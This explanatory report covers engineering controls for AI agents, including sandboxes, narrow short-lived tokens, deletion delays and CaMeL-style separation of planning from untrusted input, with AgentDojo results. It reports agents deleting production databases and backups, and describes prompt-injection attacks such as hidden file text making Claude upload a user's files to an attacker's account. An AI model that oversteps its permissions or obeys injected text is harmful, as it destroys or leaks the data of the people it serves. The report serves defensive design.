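After the accident, Railway extended its 48-hour wait to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. The agent could still have sent the same command, but the delay would almost certainly have left time to save the data, because Crane's customers needed their bookings the next morning and he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the loss. Railway does not explain whether a volume stays in use while it waits for deletion, so the delay might not have prevented an interruption.

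Crane also asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. This would have stopped the deletion if he had read the message and refused. But companies also run automated programs that routinely delete storage through the API, and each of these would have to wait for someone to answer. Delaying the deletion lets the programs carry on and costs little more than two extra days of storage.

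The table applies the same test to the main remedies that followed these four accidents. The ranks and answers are inferences from the published accounts.

| Accident and remedy | Rank | Would it have stopped the accident with everyone behaving as before? |
|---|---|---|
| S3: minimum capacity | Engineering | Yes, if AWS had set the minimum correctly |
| S3: slower removal | Engineering | Unclear without knowing the speed and when anyone noticed |
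| Replit: separate databases | Engineering | Yes, for data in the production database |
| Replit: planning-only mode | Engineering, once the user turns it on | Only if Lemkin had chosen it |
| Replit: documentation for the agent | Administrative | No |
| Kiro: mandatory peer review | Administrative | Unclear |
| Kiro: staff training | Administrative | No, because it works by changing behaviour |
| PocketOS: 48-hour delay | Engineering | It would have saved the data but not blocked the command |
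| PocketOS: clearer choice of token | Administrative | No, because the token already existed |

A delay is weaker than a block because someone has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. PocketOS's customers noticed at once, but a company might not miss an archive it opens once a year until long after the 48 hours had passed. A delay on deletion also doesn't prevent immediate harm. If the agent had used its access to send customer records to a stranger, Railway could not have taken them back.

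## Limits built into what an AI agent can do

In the production accidents, a person or an agent issued a damaging command that their permissions allowed. A company that narrows those permissions before the agent starts work relies less on the agent to follow instructions and less on users to read prompts they nearly always approve.

### Deleting old customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years. The agent might misread a date, pick the wrong table or delete the record of a customer with an open complaint. The hierarchy of controls offers several ways to limit the damage.

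Elimination means not giving the agent the power to delete records. The agent can read the database and list the old records, and an employee deletes them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. But the employee may delete a customer's record that the agent listed by mistake, and an agent that can read records may still leak them.

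Substitution gives the agent something less harmful to work on or a less harmful command. The agent might work on a copy of the database, or its delete command might move records to an archive that the company empties after 30 days. Railway's 48-hour delay has much the same effect, although as a built-in feature of the service it also fits the engineering rank. Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too, as an agent did at PocketOS. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. If privacy law requires the company to erase the records, an archive only postpones the permanent deletion.

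Engineering controls still let the agent permanently delete data, but they restrict what it can reach. Its credential works only on customers who have bought nothing in seven years. It can connect to the database but not to the rest of the internet, and it can open only one folder of files. The database also rejects more than 200 deletions an hour, a cap similar in purpose to the limits AWS put on server removals. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend refusing every tool call unless a rule permits it.

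Administrative controls tell the agent which records to delete, or ask a user to approve each deletion. (Protective equipment has no close counterpart here.)

| Rank | Control on the deletion task | Mistake that could still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The agent can only list records | An employee deletes a wrongly listed customer |
| Substitution | Deleted records stay in an archive for 30 days | Nobody misses a record until the archive is empty |
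| Engineering | The database accepts only deletions of seven-year-old records, up to 200 an hour | The agent deletes an old record that the company needs for a lawsuit |
| Administrative | A written instruction to the agent | The agent misreads or ignores it |
| Administrative | A prompt before each deletion | The user approves without checking |

The limit of 200 deletions an hour is an engineering control only if it is a setting in the database. As a sentence in the agent's instructions, it would be an administrative control, like the code freeze at Replit. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn that people can persuade an agent to ignore its instructions, but doing so would not change the database setting.

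### How a sandbox enforces its limits

When an agent's software runs a command the model proposed, the operating system controls which files the command can open and which servers it can connect to. A sandbox uses these controls to set limits before the command starts. A command that exceeds them fails, regardless of why the model proposed it or what instructions the model had received.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that uses security features built into Linux and macOS. By default, a command can change files only in the project folder. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on traffic to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The same limits apply to any script or program the command starts, including a setup script the user has never read.

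The file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent could send private keys to a stranger if it had no network limits, and could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, because commands that stayed within the limits no longer needed approval. A developer who previously answered 100 prompts a day would now answer 16. In an earlier experiment, volunteers needed 33 seconds for the most informative prompt. At that rate, the developer would spend about nine minutes a day on prompts instead of 55. The 84 percent figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it doesn't measure whether accidents fell. But it does show that an engineering control can make prompts rare enough for people to read them.

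Some ways around the sandbox remain. A process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command, so a tired user can still approve a command to run without them. The built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file tools and connections to other services still run directly on the user's computer. To confine those too, the user must run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

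Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it did not expect typical users to be able to judge shell commands. The machine can access only the folders the user shares with it, and in the original design no component could grant an exception to this limit. Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic later moved the program that directs the agent outside it, but kept the code the agent runs inside.

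### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A sandbox on an employee's laptop gives limited protection to a customer database on another computer. It can allow or block the agent's connection to the database, but once the agent is connected, the sandbox can't limit deletions to old customer records. The database has to check each deletion, which it can do using the permissions attached to the agent's credential.

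A trusted program first issues a token for the job that specifies what its holder may do, to which records and until when. The agent sends the token with every request, and the database refuses any request the token does not cover. If hidden text in a file leads the agent to send a command to delete a current customer, the database refuses it because the token covers only old customers.

Narrowing an access token's scope limits what a mistake can affect, and making it expire early limits how long anyone can misuse it. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have been harmless if it had worked only for managing web addresses, or if it had already expired. *Baseline Controls*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends narrow tokens that expire after a set time or a single use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises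 developers to match an agent's permissions to its current task instead of giving it a lasting set.

An agent can also work without holding the powerful credential. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's credential for GitHub, a website that stores code, stays outside the sandbox. The agent's software uses a weaker credential to send its request to a proxy. The proxy attaches the user's GitHub credential only after checking, for example, that the change goes to the permitted branch of the project.

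*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys other designs of this kind. In one, the user approves an exact description of an operation, and a separate custodian carries out only the operation that matches it. If the user approved deleting 200 listed customers, the custodian would not delete a 201st. In other systems, an agent that passes a token to a helper agent can narrow the token's permissions but not widen them.

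In addition to credentials, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs them, and how much data they return. The deletion agent does not need a tool that removes whole tables. It also does not need names and addresses if customer numbers and purchase dates are enough.

### Deciding what a task needs

Somebody has to decide which permissions a task requires. Unnecessary permissions make more accidents possible, and missing ones stop legitimate work.

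Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could decide which permissions an agent should have. The study used 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. Each permission counted for one, two or three points according to its risk. Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need removed 27.9 percent of the points they would have had with every permission. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

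But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of 100 test tasks, above the 10 percent limit Noyan had set beforehand for a system that blocks tasks in real use. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld necessary permissions in only 11 percent of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42 percent, compared with 23 percent for the small model. The 84.4 percent figure also counts every permission removed, including those that tasks needed. Real tasks may be harder to classify than invented ones, so the results are better evidence of the trade-off than of how the model would perform at a real company.

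Even with correct permissions, an agent may choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attributes this partly to agents planning without knowing how powerful each tool is. An agent with this information might choose the command that archives a record over the one that destroys it, but the choice would still depend on the agent.

### Combining a credential with a prompt

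A narrow credential and a prompt can work together. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 deletions and 20 of them are wrong. If a user sees a prompt for every deletion and catches 30 percent of the wrong ones, 14 wrong deletions still go through.

Now suppose the company restricts the credential so that the database rejects 15 of the 20 wrong deletions, leaving five. The software also stops showing prompts for routine deletions, so the user reads the remaining prompts more carefully and catches 60 percent of the five, and only two go through.

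In general, if W deletions are wrong, the credential blocks a share b, and the user catches a share c of the rest, then

wrong deletions that go through = W × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

| Controls | Wrong deletions that go through, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Prompt that catches 30% | 14 |
| Prompt that catches 60% | 8 |
| Credential that blocks 15 | 5 |
| Credential, then a prompt that catches 30% | 3.5 on average |
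| Credential, then a prompt that catches 60% | 2 |

The credential alone does better than either prompt alone, but that result depends on the invented numbers. A badly chosen credential that blocked only two of the 20 would do worse than the careless user.

The example also assumes that users are more careful when prompts are rarer. This is plausible, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but no experiment established the increase from 30 to 60 percent in the share of mistakes caught. The five remaining mistakes may be the hardest to notice, because the credential blocks obvious errors, such as deleting someone who bought something last week, but not errors such as deleting an old customer who is in a legal dispute. If the user catches only 20 percent of the remaining mistakes, four go through.

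The calculation also assumes that the rarer prompt appears for all five mistakes. If the software treats two of them as routine, the user can't catch those two. At a 60 percent catch rate for the other three, an average of 3.2 wrong deletions would go through. The agent must also accept a refusal without finding another way to delete the record.

Finally, the example assumes that the credential blocks none of the 980 correct deletions. If it blocked 5 percent of them, it would stop 49 correct deletions while preventing 15 wrong ones. Under the condition for hard stops in prescribing, the credential would still be worthwhile if a wrong deletion does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. That is likely if a wrong deletion is permanent and an employee can complete the blocked deletions the next day.

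### CaMeL: planning before reading

A limited credential offers less protection when an attacker wants the agent to misuse a permission it needs for its task. Suppose the company now asks the agent to read account-closure requests, delete those customers' records and email the manager a count. One request might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the whole customer list to a stranger. The agent has permission to read records and send emails, so it may be able to comply.

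CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating prompt injections by design*, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how such systems work. Applied to the account closures, the steps would be:

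1. A planning model reads the manager's instruction but none of the customers' messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts a customer number from each, deletes those records and emails the count to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. Because the plan already exists, text in a customer's message cannot add another step to it.
3. When the program needs a customer number from a message, the interpreter gives the message to a second model. This model cannot use tools. It can only return a value.
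4. The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the planning model. It attaches a label that records where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Any result computed from labelled values inherits their restrictions. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. It can refuse to send data to someone who may not read it, or to perform a sensitive action based on an untrusted value.

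The fixed plan determines which actions the agent can take, and the labels determine which data those actions can use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a fixed plan alone does not protect the data. The hidden text cannot make the agent email a stranger, because the plan contains no such email. But the text might still make the second model return another customer's number, and the program would then delete the wrong record.

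A policy that accepts only trusted customer numbers would prevent this mistake, but it would also block every genuine request, because the numbers in those requests come from customers' messages too.

### What CaMeL's checks cost

In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents carry out simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers' instructions are hidden in the data. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, complete up to 30 percent fewer of these tasks because their policies also restrict harmless work.

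Garby and colleagues, who developed a competing system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found a larger loss.

| Result for CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Tasks completed with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks without policy checks | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks with policy checks | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

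The test had only 16 tasks, each repeated three times, so the completion rates are imprecise. Some of the attacked runs also did not finish. Even so, separating the two models stopped more than 99 percent of attacks without any policy checks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never use. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

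The checks may be more useful outside the benchmark. AgentDojo appeared in 2024, before CaMeL, so it could not have included attacks designed to beat CaMeL. An attacker who could guess the plan might concentrate on corrupting the values it uses.

Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, lets a plan mark a particular untrusted value as trusted. It completed 75 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.2, and across three models the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The researchers have a machine-checked proof that Randori's labels work as specified, but the proof doesn't cover whether a user was right to trust a file.

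Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates understate the value of these systems. In the usual comparison, a protected agent must finish without human help, while an unprotected one effectively has unlimited approval. In practice, the protected agent could ask a person to approve only the actions that fail a check. The researchers found that basic labels cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

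The agent Prudentia is given the policies in advance and tries to plan around them, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can also ask a user to vouch for a piece of data once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each of the ten actions. This removes nine prompts but makes the remaining one more important, because a user who misses a malicious item in the list approves it along with the others. The study counted the approvals needed on harmless tasks and did not test whether people gave better answers.

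Planning in advance is harder when an agent uses a computer through its screen, because the planning model cannot see which buttons or messages will appear. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write branches for situations the agent might encounter, such as a pop-up covering the page. The average plan was 213 lines long, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. Under this design, the strongest agent they tested kept 57 percent of its normal performance with five attempts at each task, and 28 percent with one. Misleading content on the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch.

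*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes a less restrictive arrangement. The user lists trusted websites and email contacts once, and the planning model then sees the screen with untrusted content hidden. The model has more information than it would if it planned without seeing the screen, but a mistake in the user's list could expose it to an attacker's text.

### Where built-in limits fail

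*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2026 agents passed boundaries that their developers had intended to hold. How well an engineering control works depends on how it is designed and configured.

Misconfiguration is the simplest failure. If an administrator gives the deletion agent a role that covers all customers, the database will enforce the wrong limit. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software had held up well in its products, while components it had built itself had failed. For example, Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run code before the user answered. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading the settings.

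An agent can also do harm without breaking any limit. Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to run. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy had checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Approving a domain permits everything an agent can do there, which may be more than the person who approved it intended. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

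Permissions can also go out of date. Suppose the company approves deleting a customer's record on Monday, the customer buys something on Tuesday, and the agent deletes the record on Wednesday. Zhou and Zhang recommend reassessing permission as the work proceeds, because checking only the initial request misses such changes. Here, the database should recheck the purchase date just before deleting the record.

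Tighter limits reduce some of these risks but block more legitimate work. Labels like CaMeL's can spread through a whole system. If an agent reads one confidential record, a cautious system may treat everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential, including a harmless message that the job is finished. Gregory and colleagues simulated this in groups of agents that passed information to one another. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents slowed the spread. Using more agents also slowed it, but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement prevented the problem completely, so the researchers conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

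Isolation can also interfere with other safeguards. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers administrators activity logs instead, but acknowledges that the logs do not replace live monitoring.

Users who cannot do their work because of access controls may widen the agent's credential or turn off its sandbox, like the fitter who taped down a machine's door switch. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging these controls by how often they block legitimate actions and how much work they create for users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

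### The same order in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar order of preference to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 9* (European Commission text, as amended to 27 July 2026), the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must then add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give the organisations that use the system the required information and, where appropriate, training.

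These steps closely resemble ISO 12100's sequence of safe design, safeguarding and information for use. The remaining risk must be acceptable, so a provider cannot address a serious hazard only by describing it in the manual.

The rule applies only to high-risk systems and concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would not cover every agent that can delete a database. The loss of a company's booking records, for example, would not automatically count as such a risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

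Paragraph 5 also does not rank control measures against each other. A provider might therefore argue that an approval prompt satisfies the middle step, whereas an engineer using NIOSH's list would first look for a control that works without the user's attention.
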